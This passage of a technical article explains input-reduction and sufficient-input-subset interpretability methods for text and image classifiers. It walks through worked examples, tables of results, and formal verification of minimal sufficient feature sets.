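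In a SQuAD paragraph about the Super Bowl, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The question is where the Broncos practiced. The table shows every step of the reduction, with the probabilities of the first and last words of the model's answer, "Stanford University".

| Question | First word | Last word | Deleted next |
|---|---|---|---|
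| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super ? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super ? | 0.40 | 0.50 | – |

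The first deletion, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable. The paragraph mentions two teams with two practice grounds, and without that word a reader cannot tell which team the question is about. Yet "Broncos" had the lowest score of all the words, and deleting it only raises the product of the two probabilities, which DrQA uses to choose its answer, from 0.80 to 0.81.

The next four deletions damage the grammar, but the model stays confident, with a product of 0.84 when the question reads "Where did practice Super ?". Deleting "Where" then lowers the product to 0.20. The answer stays the same because no other span has a higher product. Feng and colleagues describe the model's confidence as high throughout this reduction, which is true of the first six lines but not the last.

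They argue that the fault lies in the model, not the scoring. "Broncos" scored low because the model did stay confident without it. A heatmap of the full question would have exposed this problem, since "Broncos" would not have stood out. But other faults appear only after several harmless-looking deletions, and that heatmap cannot reveal them. This is their main reason for following the reduction to its end, and the table supports it. A reader could not tell from the first line that the model will be just as confident about "Where did practice Super ?".

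The table does not show whether the model ignores the team's name. The model might use the name when it is there and fall back on a default answer when it is missing. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would test this, because the answer should change to San Jose State only if the model uses the name.

A person given the shortened question would ask which team it means. Models still do this poorly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that included underspecified and unanswerable questions. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average. The questions were in ordinary language, not fragments, so the results are more relevant to the missing team name than to the broken grammar.

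### When the ranking turns over

Another SQuAD example shows second-order sensitivity, in which a deletion that barely changes the prediction changes how the remaining words rank by score. The paragraph describes a contest in which Death Wish Coffee won a free commercial from the software brand QuickBooks. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest ?"

The search first deletes "contest". Of the nine words that remain, counting the question mark, "advertisement" has the highest score and "QuickBooks" the lowest, so the search deletes "QuickBooks". The score for "advertisement" then drops from the highest to the lowest, and the search deletes it next. It goes on to delete "company", "free", the question mark, "to", "due" and "won", in that order, leaving only "What". The scores in this example came from leave-one-out, so the change in rank of "advertisement"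 is not an error in the gradient estimate.

A short calculation shows how a word with a score near zero can have this effect. Write s(j | x) for the exact removal score of word j in the text x. From the definition of the removal score, it follows that for any two words i and j

s(j | x without i) − s(j | x) = s(i | x without j) − s(i | x).

Both sides equal f(x without i) + f(x without j) − f(x) − f(x without both), where f is the model's confidence in its original answer. The left side is the change in j's score when i is deleted. If i scores zero in the full text, that change equals the score i would have if j were missing. The search never computes this number when it decides to delete i, so a low score does not indicate how the deletion will change the ranking of the remaining words.

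Let i be "QuickBooks" and j be "advertisement". The score of "advertisement" fell, so the left side is negative, and the right side must be too. If "QuickBooks" scored close to zero at first, its score must be negative in a question without "advertisement". This means the model would be less sure of its answer to "What company won free due to QuickBooks ?" than to the same question without "QuickBooks". The opposite happens in the review with "superb" and "wonderful", where deleting one word makes the other matter more.

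In a model that computes a weighted sum, a word's score doesn't depend on which other words are present, and both sides of the equation are always zero. People tend to read a heatmap as if it described such a model, with each word contributing its own share to the answer. Feng and colleagues warn that this reading can mislead when a model combines words in more complicated ways. Researchers had already shown that they could alter an image to change its heatmap without changing the prediction, but they had to search for the alteration, whereas Feng and colleagues only had to delete the least important word.

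However, if all the scores lie within a hundredth of each other, a tiny change in score can move a word from first place to last. Anyone who uses the method to criticize heatmaps should therefore compare the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

### Other models and earlier stages of training

Feng and colleagues used SNLI to test whether reduced sentences work only for the network that produced them, which could be due to a quirk of that network's weights. They took 50 examples reduced with BiMPM from each of the three labels and gave them to a model with a different architecture, the Decomposable Attention Model. It gave the same answer for 122 of the 150 examples (81.3%). Guessing evenly among the three labels would match about a third of the time.

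This is good evidence that the result isn't a quirk of one network, but it doesn't rule out explanations that involve what the two models share. Both were trained on the same dataset, and both still received the whole premise as input. The test also had no comparison with sentences shortened by removing words at random, so it can't show how much of the agreement depends on which words the search kept.

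Longpre and colleagues made a similar comparison on SQuAD, but measured whether models keep the same words rather than whether they give the same answer. They trained ten models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training data, and compared the reduced questions in pairs. The overlap, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of words that appear in either question, averaged 57.1%. For questions shortened at random to the same lengths, it was 13.8%. Between different architectures, the overlap was 26.0% to 32.1%, still about twice the random level. The choice of remaining words therefore depends on more than chance, but the exact words vary a good deal between architectures.

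Feng and colleagues also tested whether the models had trained for too long. Late in training, a network's confidence can keep rising without any gain in accuracy, so an earlier version might be less confident on fragments. They saved DrQA after every pass through the training data and repeated the reduction on each version. The earlier versions gave similar results. This suggests that overtraining is not the whole explanation, and it led them to try a different training objective that rewards uncertainty on reduced inputs.

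### Using the method to diagnose errors

Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019), in *AllenNLP Interpret*, included input reduction in an open-source toolkit for language models. When a model gives several outputs for one sentence, the toolkit reduces the sentence separately for each. In one example, a model had to tag the names of people, organizations and places in a sentence. The word "named" was enough for the person tag, "at" for the organization tag and "in downtown" for the location tag. Wallace and colleagues list input reduction among the toolkit's adversarial attacks because the remaining words are usually nonsensical, but they also present "in downtown" as a decision rule uncovered by the method.

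*Adapt or Get Left Behind* used the method to find out why sentiment models make mistakes. The task was to decide whether a review is positive, negative or neutral about one thing, such as a restaurant's staff. The study compared ordinary BERT with versions trained further on restaurant or laptop reviews, and reduced the same sentences for each model.

In one sentence, the staff "should be a bit more friendly". Ordinary BERT wrongly classified this as positive, and its reduced input was "friendly". Both adapted versions correctly classified it as negative, and their reduced inputs contained "should be". The study suggests that these versions had learned from reviews that "should be" often introduces a complaint. In another sentence, a laptop "does not have a disc drive". Human annotators labelled this neutral, but the laptop version classified it as negative, and its reduced input was "not".

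The disc-drive case fits a wider pattern, since the laptop version's most frequent remaining error was mistaking neutral statements for negative ones. However, the individual sentences are selected illustrations, and a reduced input shows which words are enough for an answer, not which words the answer depends on. One could test whether the word "not" causes the error or the model treats any missing part as negative by changing the sentence to "the latest version comes without a disc drive" and checking whether the answer changes.

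## Reducing an image to a sufficient set of pixels

Feng and colleagues' word search stops at the first deletion that changes the answer, and it lets confidence fall until then. The sufficient input subset (SIS) method of Carter and colleagues instead requires confidence to reach a threshold τ, and it keeps removing features until none are left. They introduced it in 2019 for text, DNA and small images of digits, and later adapted it to photographs with tens of thousands of pixels.

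### The three procedures

The method applies to an input x only if the model's confidence f(x) is at least τ. It looks for a small set of features S for which f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S is the input with every feature outside S replaced by its average value. The search has three parts.

1. **BackSelect** puts the features in order. At each step it tries hiding every remaining feature in turn, hides the one whose loss leaves confidence highest, and places it on top of a stack. It stops when every feature is hidden, so the last one to go is on top.
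2. **FindSIS** builds the subset. It starts with everything hidden and restores features from the top of the stack until confidence reaches τ.
3. **SIScollection** looks for more subsets. It hides the first subset permanently, runs the other two procedures on the remaining features, and repeats this until those features can no longer bring confidence up to τ.

In one beer review, SIScollection found three separate subsets of words, each sufficient for a positive aroma rating. The subsets never share a feature, which keeps the collection short and the computation manageable. However, the collection leaves out sufficient subsets that overlap with ones already found. For example, suppose pixel A is sufficient with either B or C. If the method finds A and B first, it hides both, so it never finds A and C.

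If confidence already reaches τ when every feature is hidden, the method returns no subset. The model is then giving its default answer, and Carter and colleagues argue that it is hard to say which part of the input is responsible. Longpre and colleagues' word search instead counted an empty question as a valid result.

### Why the search runs until nothing is left

Stopping BackSelect as soon as confidence drops below τ would be quicker, but it could miss a smaller set of pixels that still gives confidence of at least τ. An invented example with five pixels and τ = 0.7 shows how.

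| Pixels still visible | Confidence | Hidden next |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.95 | C |
| A, B, D, E | 0.96 | E |
| A, B, D | 0.66 | A |
| B, D | 0.74 | D |
| B | 0.40 | B |
| none | 0.10 | – |

Confidence first falls below 0.7 when E is hidden, so a search that stopped there would return A, B, D and E. But with C and E hidden, pixel A lowers confidence in the answer, and hiding it brings confidence back up to 0.74. FindSIS starts from the bottom row, restores B and then D, and returns only those two pixels.

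Carter and colleagues found a dip of this kind in an image of a handwritten 9, also with τ = 0.7. Stopping at the first crossing would have given a set with a confidence of 0.700. FindSIS returned a smaller set, with a confidence of 0.704, that showed the pattern behind the decision more clearly.

Such dips are possible because image classifiers are not monotonic, which means that a sufficient set can stop being sufficient when more of the original image is added. Kelly and Chockler (2025) give an example in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. ResNet50 labels a photograph "ladybug" and gives the same label to a small set of the photograph's pixels, but restoring just 10 to 20 more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

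When the exact search runs to the end, removing any single feature from a subset it returns takes confidence below τ. In the table, for example, BackSelect hid D because this left the highest confidence, 0.40. Hiding B instead would have left at most 0.40, so neither pixel can be removed while the other stays. It may still be possible to remove several features together, and there may be a smaller sufficient set that BackSelect never reached.

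### Handwritten digits

The subsets made sense on handwritten digits. Carter and colleagues grouped the subsets for the digit 4 by similarity, and one group consisted of parallel slanted lines, a pattern that no other digit contains. The method doesn't require the pixels to be connected, so the search did not impose these strokes.

The subsets also differed between two networks with similar accuracy. For a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, a connected stroke covering a small part of the digit was usually enough. For a simpler network without such filters, the sufficient pixels were spread over the whole digit. Carter and colleagues concluded that the convolutional network would more easily mistake other handwritten characters for a 4 if they shared a stroke with it. A user who knew only the networks' accuracy would have had no reason to expect this.

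### Batched Gradient SIS

The exact search is practical for small images. Carter and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, whose photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, and finding each subset took 30 to 60 seconds. They developed Batched Gradient SIS for the larger photographs in ImageNet.

1. Start with a mask M that is 0 everywhere, so that every pixel is visible.
2. Compute the gradient of confidence with respect to the mask, in one forward and one backward pass.
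3. Among the visible pixels, hide the k with the highest mask gradients. These have the lowest removal scores.
4. Put this batch on top of the stack and return to step 2, until no pixel is visible.
5. Restore batches from the top of the stack, running the model after each one, until confidence reaches τ.
6. To find another subset, keep the first one hidden and repeat the procedure on the other pixels.

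A pixel's three colour values count as one feature, so they are removed and restored together. The table shows how much work it takes to order all the pixels.

| Search | 32 × 32 image | 299 × 299 image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one pixel at a time | 524,800 forward passes | about 4 billion forward passes |
| Gradient, one pixel at a time | 1,024 gradient computations | 89,401 gradient computations |
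| Gradient, 100 pixels at a time | 11 gradient computations | 895 gradient computations |

At the speed of the CIFAR-10 searches, 4 billion forward passes for a single photograph would take roughly three to five days, and a network for large images takes longer per pass. In the gradient search, restoring the pixels adds little computation, since a subset covering a tenth of the photograph needs about 90 more forward passes.

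The faster search, Batched Gradient SIS, still finds sufficient sets of pixels, but they may be larger than those from the exact search. Restoring pixels 100 at a time can add up to 99 more than needed, which is only about 0.1% of the photograph. A more serious drawback is that the result may contain individual pixels that could be removed while leaving the set sufficient. Ruling this out requires trying every remaining pixel and hiding the one whose loss leaves confidence highest, but the gradient only estimates which pixel that is.

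### How few pixels are enough

In their study of overinterpretation, Carter and colleagues applied the exact search, with τ = 0.99, to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Of the 10,000 test images, they searched all those that a network classified with at least 99% confidence.

| Network | Parameters | Images searched | Mean subset | Pixels out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.27 million | 7,829 | 2.36% | about 24 |
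| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 8,596 | 2.53% | about 26 |
| VGG16 | 14.7 million | 9,048 | 2.18% | about 22 |

The networks differ in size by a factor of more than 50, but their pixel subsets are almost equally small. The averages exclude images on which a network had lower confidence. Subset sizes also varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

Carter and colleagues also kept a fixed 5% of each test image, the last 51 or so pixels that BackSelect removed. Networks trained on whole photographs were almost as accurate on these pixels as on the full images (94.8% versus 95.2% for ResNet18). With a random 5% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing among ten labels, so the result depends on which pixels are kept. New networks could also learn to classify from the selected pixels alone.

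The networks were also slightly more confident on the selected 5% than on the full images, by an average of 0.035 for ResNet20, 0.016 for ResNet18 and 0.012 for VGG16. Carter and colleagues regard this as a sign of severe overinterpretation. But we should expect some increase because the search first removes pixels that lower confidence in the answer, so the increase alone is weaker evidence of overinterpretation than the small number of pixels.

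On ImageNet, Batched Gradient SIS was run with a threshold of τ = 0.9 on Inception v3, a convolutional network that chooses among 1,000 labels. The mean subset was 9.14% of the photograph, or about 8,200 pixels, roughly a 90 by 90 square. This figure isn't directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the threshold was lower. FindSIS restores pixels in a fixed order, so at τ = 0.99 the subsets for the same photographs would be at least as large.

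The average also hides a wide spread between labels.

| Largest mean subsets | Share of image | Smallest mean subsets | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| English foxhound | 40.0% | bearskin (a tall fur hat) | 1.1% |
| bee eater | 28.4% | bath towel | 1.3% |
| trolleybus | 27.7% | wallet | 1.4% |
| Japanese spaniel | 27.3% | fire screen | 1.7% |
| whippet | 27.0% | coffeepot | 1.9% |

Three of the five labels with the largest subsets are dog breeds. ImageNet contains more than 100 breeds, and a network that is 90% sure of an English foxhound must have ruled out beagles and similar hounds. That may take more of the picture, although the sizes alone don't show why these subsets are larger. The extremes are also partly due to chance. The search covered 23,080 photographs, an average of 23 per label, and the highest and lowest of 1,000 averages based on so few images tend to exaggerate the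 true range.

### Where the pixels are

Many of the ImageNet subsets lay mostly outside the labelled object. The subset for a pizza traced the plate and the table around it, the one for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light and a street sign consisted of pixels in the sky. Carter and colleagues mapped the subsets of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs and found that the pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the objects are often near the centre. They concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds and warned that it might do poorly on photographs of other round things on tables.

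Some of these cases are more troubling than others. A person who saw bamboo might well guess "panda", but nobody could tell from a patch of sky that the photograph shows a traffic light. The pizza warning could be tested by showing the network an empty plate on a table. A sufficient subset can't settle the matter, because it shows only that the plate's pixels are enough when average values replace everything else, and a real photograph would have other things in those places.

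The locations of the remaining pixels also depend on details of the search. In the CIFAR-10 results, the 5% of pixels kept for ResNet20 were concentrated along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues suspected that ties were responsible. When hiding any one of several pixels would leave exactly the same recorded confidence, their program chose among them by a fixed rule. Ties can easily arise when a network is very confident, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds every probability above about 0.99999997 to 1. A program that always hides the first tied pixel, counting from the top left, would clear the top of the image and leave the bottom.

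To check this, they added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to each confidence value, so that chance would decide the ties. They ran the search three times on each of 1,000 test images, and the surviving pixels were now concentrated near the centre. The original border pattern had therefore come largely from how the program broke ties, even though the network did classify those border pixels correctly. Maps of where sufficient subsets lie are more reliable when ties are broken at random.

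The choice of search also affects which pixels remain. When Carter and colleagues ran the gradient search on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, removing one pixel at a time, the subsets clustered at the edges of the images, unlike those from the exact search on the same network. They argue that both searches find pixels that are sufficient, because both check their results with the model. They add that people can't make sense of either kind of subset, so overinterpretation doesn't depend on which search one uses.

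That reply supports the claim about overinterpretation, but not the claim that Inception v3 relies on backgrounds. If one network has sufficient subsets both at the edges and elsewhere, a map of either kind doesn't show which pixels the network uses when it is given the whole photograph. The border pattern on ImageNet came from the gradient search, and the exact search is too slow for the same comparison there.

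The other warning is that a sufficient subset may lie where a saliency heatmap is dark, because the ImageNet search often hid the most salient pixels first.

### Robust networks and vision transformers

Carter and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which might have been expected to do better because earlier work had suggested that such networks rely on more meaningful features. They show sparse subsets of pixels, with no recognizable object, that this network classified with at least 99% confidence. They conclude that adversarial robustness does not by itself prevent overinterpretation.

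The other was a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. Transformers had been more robust than convolutional networks to some changes in their inputs. This one labelled 83.9% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, against 77.2% for Inception v3. Batched Gradient SIS again found nonsensical subsets of pixels that kept confidence at 90% or more.

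Both results rest on examples, without average subset sizes. The examples show that neither kind of network is immune to overinterpretation, but they aren't enough to tell whether the problem is milder in these networks than in ordinary convolutional ones.

### Studies of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the SIS procedure, in its exact or gradient form, on vision models from 2025 or 2026. Several studies from those years use other methods to look for sufficient image regions for ImageNet classifiers. They often find compact regions on the object, whereas Carter and colleagues found scattered pixels. Much of this difference could come from how the searches were done.

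The closest work is a comparison of 15 models by Kelly and colleagues. Their program, ReX, divides an image into four parts, covers every combination of the parts, and records which combinations leave the model's label unchanged. It subdivides the useful parts and repeats the process from different random divisions, 20 times by default, to rank the pixels. Finally, it restores the pixels in order of rank until the model gives the original label again.

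| Family | Mean size of the sufficient set in its three models |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0% to 8.1% |
| EVA | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| ViT | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4% to 14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% |

ViT is the standard vision transformer. EVA is a version designed for very large models, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network redesigned to resemble a vision transformer. The weights date from February 2024 or earlier, so even this study does not cover the newest models. It suggests that strong recent networks can still make the same prediction from very little of the image.

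Both studies tested Inception v3, and its sufficient sets averaged 23.9% of the pixels in the study by Kelly and colleagues and 9.14% in the study by Carter and colleagues. The ReX sets are larger even though ReX requires only the same label, while Batched Gradient SIS also requires 90% confidence. One likely reason is that ReX ranks pixels through the blocks that contain them, which favours connected regions, while the gradient search can pick isolated pixels from anywhere. The samples also differ, since Carter and colleagues left out every photograph on which the network was less than 90% confident, while Kelly and colleagues drew theirs at random. The studies' findings also conflict on whether misclassified images have smaller or larger sufficient sets.

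ReX sets nearly always lie inside or overlap the outline that people draw around the object, but sets from different networks share few pixels. Kelly and colleagues compared the best model of each family using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. The coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means the sets are identical.

A set of pixels chosen only to keep the same label can leave the network barely confident. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of its pixels gets the same label with a confidence of only 0.04, which is still the highest because the remaining probability is spread over 999 other labels. They therefore propose sets with a minimum confidence. One such set for the washbasin reached 0.757, higher than the confidence on the full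 photograph. To match the original 0.6, they had to add pixels that lowered the confidence, until the set covered 82% of the image. A minimum confidence, as in SIS, rules out barely confident sets without requiring the set to include evidence against the label.

Other studies optimize a mask with gradients instead of removing pixels one by one. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) used this approach on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-101 and a ViT, and its masks often kept the whole object. The result depended on which output the mask had to preserve. With ordinary probabilities, where the labels compete, the mask for one animal kept only its head and tail, which set it apart from similar classes. When the score gave most of its weight to the label's own strength, the mask also kept the other parts of the animal that indicated its class.

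*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) cites SIS as the source of its idea of sufficiency. Its method, SEAMS, gives every pixel a mask value between 0 and 1, then adjusts these values to make the mask as small as possible while keeping the network's output close to the original. It replaces hidden pixels with a mixture of two altered versions of the same image, one blurred and one heavily distorted. At each step it randomly shifts, crops, rotates or recolours the masked image, and the output still has to stay the same.

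The masks mostly cover recognizable parts of objects. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by interpolation, two vision transformers gave the original label an average probability of 74.2% and 76.3%. When the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients, the averages were 51.0% and 49.6%. The first two averages are good for so small a part of the image, but the spread is wide, and many individual sets of pixels would fall below a threshold of 0.9.

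The random shifts and rotations may explain much of the difference from the subsets of Carter and colleagues. Scattered single pixels that work in one exact arrangement are unlikely to work after the image is shifted or rotated, so an optimizer that has to allow for these changes will favour larger, connected parts. SIS tests only the original arrangement. The replacement also matters, because a blurred copy still shows colours and rough shapes. Trędowicz and colleagues say that their masks are sufficient only with this blurred filling.

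The masks also differ between networks. Masks for ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny shared about 12% to 13% of the area that either covered, while masks from repeated runs on the same network shared 52% to 62%. Random variation in the optimization therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and the two networks seem to need different parts of the same photograph.

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) borrows delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program. The search splits a set of units in two and tries removing each half. If neither half can be removed without changing the label, it tries smaller pieces, and it stops when removing any single remaining unit would change the label. The exact SIS search gives the same guarantee for single features, but uses a confidence threshold instead of the label.

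The units, however, are signals inside the network. In a convolutional network they are the outputs of the last layer of filters, and in a transformer they are the patch representations that enter the final block. By that point, earlier blocks have repeatedly mixed information between patches. A small sufficient set of patch representations may therefore carry information from the whole photograph, so it doesn't show that the pixels at those positions would be enough.

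*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) is more relevant to the question of backgrounds because it covers parts of the input image itself. It scored the patches of a ViT-B/16 by how strongly their internal features correspond to the network's summary of the image. Most high-scoring patches showed background. Covering up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest scores, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it slightly. Low-scoring patches more often showed the object, and covering them first reduced accuracy by up to 60%.

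For this network, the object matters a great deal and most of the background is unnecessary. Some subsets of background pixels could still be sufficient. The study covered whole patches according to a ranking, whereas Batched Gradient SIS searches for the particular pixels that keep confidence high. A network that normally recognizes an object by its shape may still respond to a few well-chosen pixels beside it.

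## Checking how small and how reliable the reduced set is

The exact SIS search ends with about 24 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and running the network on them confirms that they are enough to keep its confidence high. This test does not show whether fewer pixels would also be enough, or whether these would still be enough if the other pixels were filled with something other than average values.

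### Three meanings of "minimal"

A sufficient set can be minimal in three senses:

- It is single-feature minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient.
- It is subset-minimal if no smaller selection of its own features is sufficient.
- It is a smallest set if no sufficient set anywhere in the input has fewer features.

A smallest set is always subset-minimal, and a subset-minimal set is always single-feature minimal. The reverse doesn't hold in either case.

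In 2019 Carter and colleagues made subset minimality one of their criteria for a sufficient input subset, but their Proposition 1 proves only that the returned set is single-feature minimal and that no smaller set BackSelect passed through was sufficient. In an invented example of this gap, a review reads "good, not bad", the threshold τ is 0.7, and a sentiment model has these confidences in the label "positive".

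| Words present | Confidence |
|---|---|
| good, not, bad | 0.90 |
| not, bad | 0.60 |
| good, not | 0.50 |
| good, bad | 0.50 |
| good | 0.90 |
| not | 0.30 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| none | 0.40 |

The set of all three words is single-feature minimal, because removing any one word drops the confidence below 0.7. It isn't subset-minimal, because "good" is enough by itself. BackSelect hides "good" first because the remaining pair, "not bad", has the highest confidence of the three pairs. It therefore never tries "good" alone, and FindSIS has to restore all three words.

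Proposition 1 depends on BackSelect determining exactly which feature matters least at every step. Batched Gradient SIS only estimates this and handles pixels in groups, so even the single-feature guarantee no longer holds.

A final check can restore single-feature minimality. It hides each remaining pixel in turn, leaves it hidden if confidence stays at τ or above, and repeats until a complete round removes nothing. For the average ImageNet subset of about 8,200 pixels, one round takes one forward pass per pixel, or about half a minute at most at the speed of the original gradient search.

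### When one feature would have been enough

Even a subset-minimal set can be much larger than necessary. Suppose a model reaches its decision if the input contains either feature A or all of B, C and D. Its confidence is 0.95 when B, C and D are all present, 0.90 when A is present but at least one of the others is missing, and 0.10 in all other cases. The threshold is 0.8.

| Features present | Confidence without A | Confidence without B, C or D | Removed next |
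|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.95 | 0.90 | A |
| B, C, D | – | 0.10 | none can go |

The greedy search removes A first because B, C and D together give slightly more confidence. It ends with {B, C, D}, from which nothing more can be removed, although {A} alone would have been enough. The removal scores in this example are exact, so estimating them better would not help.

Searching for more subsets helps here, because SIScollection finds {A} if it hides B, C and D and starts again. Carter and colleagues prove that when confidence is the maximum of several functions of separate feature groups, as it is here, the method returns the groups in order of confidence, not size. Comparing the sizes of all the subsets found is therefore better than reporting only the first.

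Finding a smallest set with certainty may require testing every combination of features if the model is arbitrary. This is practical for short texts but quickly becomes impractical for images. If the smallest sufficient part of an 11-word question has two words, testing combinations in order of size will find it within 67 runs of the model: one for the empty question, 11 for single words and 55 for pairs. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, ruling out every set of three pixels takes 178 million runs, or three to six hours at the speed of the exact SIS search. Ruling out sets of four would take one to two months, and the subsets SIS finds have about 24 pixels.

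### Sufficient for every value in a range

All of these tests fill the rest of the input with one replacement value. A set that is sufficient with the average value may fail with another. Research on provable explanations therefore uses a stricter definition. For a permitted distance ε, a set S is sufficient if the model gives the same label to every input x′ such that

- x′_i = x_i for every feature i in S, and
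- |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every other feature.

This covers infinitely many inputs, but usually only ones very close to the original. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) used ε = 0.01 for handwritten digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. Changes this small don't remove the other pixels. If no such change to the whole image alters the network's answer, the empty set counts as sufficient, whereas SIS would still need to find some pixels. The size of a verified set therefore depends heavily on how easily small changes can alter the network's answer.

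A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about all inputs in a range. Bassan and colleagues illustrate one method, interval propagation, with a small network that has three inputs, three hidden neurons and two output scores. For the input (0, 1, 1), the scores are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. To test whether the second and third inputs are sufficient, the verifier fixes both at 1 and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1.

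One hidden neuron has weights 2, 2 and 1, so its value lies between 0·2 + 1·2 + 1·1 = 3 and 1·2 + 1·2 + 1·1 = 5. The same calculation gives ranges for the other neurons and then for the scores. The score for class 1 is between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 is between 46 and 55. Because these ranges don't overlap, no permitted value of the first input can change the answer.

If the ranges overlap, the answer may still be safe, because interval propagation lets every neuron take its extreme value independently, even when no single input could produce all those extremes together. Stronger verifiers handle this with branch-and-bound. In networks with ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, the verifier takes a neuron that could do either and treats the two cases separately, which gives tighter ranges in each. With k such neurons there can be up to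 2^k cases. The verifier also searches for a counterexample, a permitted input that changes the label, and ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

The usual way to find a small verified set is to start with every feature fixed and free them one at a time. A feature stays free if the verifier proves that the label still can't change. Fixing more features only shrinks the range of inputs to check, so adding features to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient. This means that one round is enough and that a single-feature minimal set is also subset-minimal, so the "good, not bad" problem disappears. The A-or-BCD problem remains, because the result still depends on the order in which features are freed.

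### What verification costs

Bassan and colleagues reduce the work by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs ranges that are guaranteed to contain the original network's scores, so any set proved sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The method cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

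Bassan and colleagues also checked subsets found by SIS on 100 images from each dataset. The verified definition held for 22% of the subsets for digits, 6% for traffic signs and none for CIFAR-10. These results are a reason not to treat an SIS subset as a guarantee, but they don't show that SIS failed its own test, which uses average values and a confidence threshold. An SIS subset leaves most of the image free to change, and Bassan and colleagues say their CIFAR-10 network was not very robust even to tiny changes.

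De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that provably minimal sets are feasible only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLU neurons. They tested much larger image classifiers trained for robustness, giving the verifier 60 seconds per query. If the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, the usual method keeps that pixel fixed. Their alternative marks it as unknown and lets it vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

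| Digit classifier | Method | Pixels in the set (of 784) | Pixels with a counterexample | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | usual | 248 | 0 | 45 minutes |
| 3 layers | alternative | 255 | 160 | 10 minutes |
| 7 layers | usual | 452 | 0 | 4 hours |
| 7 layers | alternative | 457 | 207 | 1.2 hours |

With the usual method, every pixel in the set was kept because a check timed out. The sets are provably sufficient, but nobody knows how many of their pixels are necessary. The alternative separates pixels with a counterexample from those that remain unknown. However, each counterexample may also change the unknown pixels, so it doesn't prove that the pixel being tested is necessary in the original set. The results for the larger network are averages over only three images. Its verified sets cover more than half the image, which is too much to be very informative.

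### A model class with an easier answer

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, make the problem easier by restricting the model. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

In the two-class case, the model answers "yes" if the total is at least 0. Since the contributions add up, the largest fall in the total that several free features can cause together is the sum of the largest falls that each can cause alone. The method uses a verifier to rank the features by their largest possible fall, then frees those with the smallest falls first.

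Suppose the total is 5.5 and five features could lower it by 4, 1, 2, 2 and 6. Freeing them in that order uses 4 + 1 = 5, so the other three have to stay fixed. Freeing the smallest first uses 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and leaves only two fixed. No other choice leaves fewer fixed, so these two form a smallest set.

Once the features are in order, a binary search finds where to stop, so the number of queries to the whole model grows with the logarithm of the number of features. For a general network, the usual method needs one query per feature to find a subset-minimal set, and finding a smallest set can take exponentially many. Bassan and colleagues compared their method with the usual one, which freed the least sensitive features first.

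| Dataset | Smallest set | Time | Usual method's set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features | 36 s | 16.3 features | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features | 133 s | 3.8 features | 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features | 318 s | 9.5 features | 250 s |

The gain is large on the breast cancer data but small on the credit data, where a good order already gave sets of almost the smallest size. On the loan data, the new method was slower.

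They also replaced each proof with a test of 1,000 evenly spaced values. The test took only five to seven seconds, but a verifier could confirm 31% of the resulting sets for credit and 25% for loans. Testing a reduced input with several replacement values is therefore a sensible check but not a proof.

In an additive model, one feature can't change what another contributes, so the model can't capture how "not" changes the meaning of "bad". This limit can be acceptable for a table of medical or financial measurements, but it rules out most of what image and language models do.

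### Delta debugging inside a network

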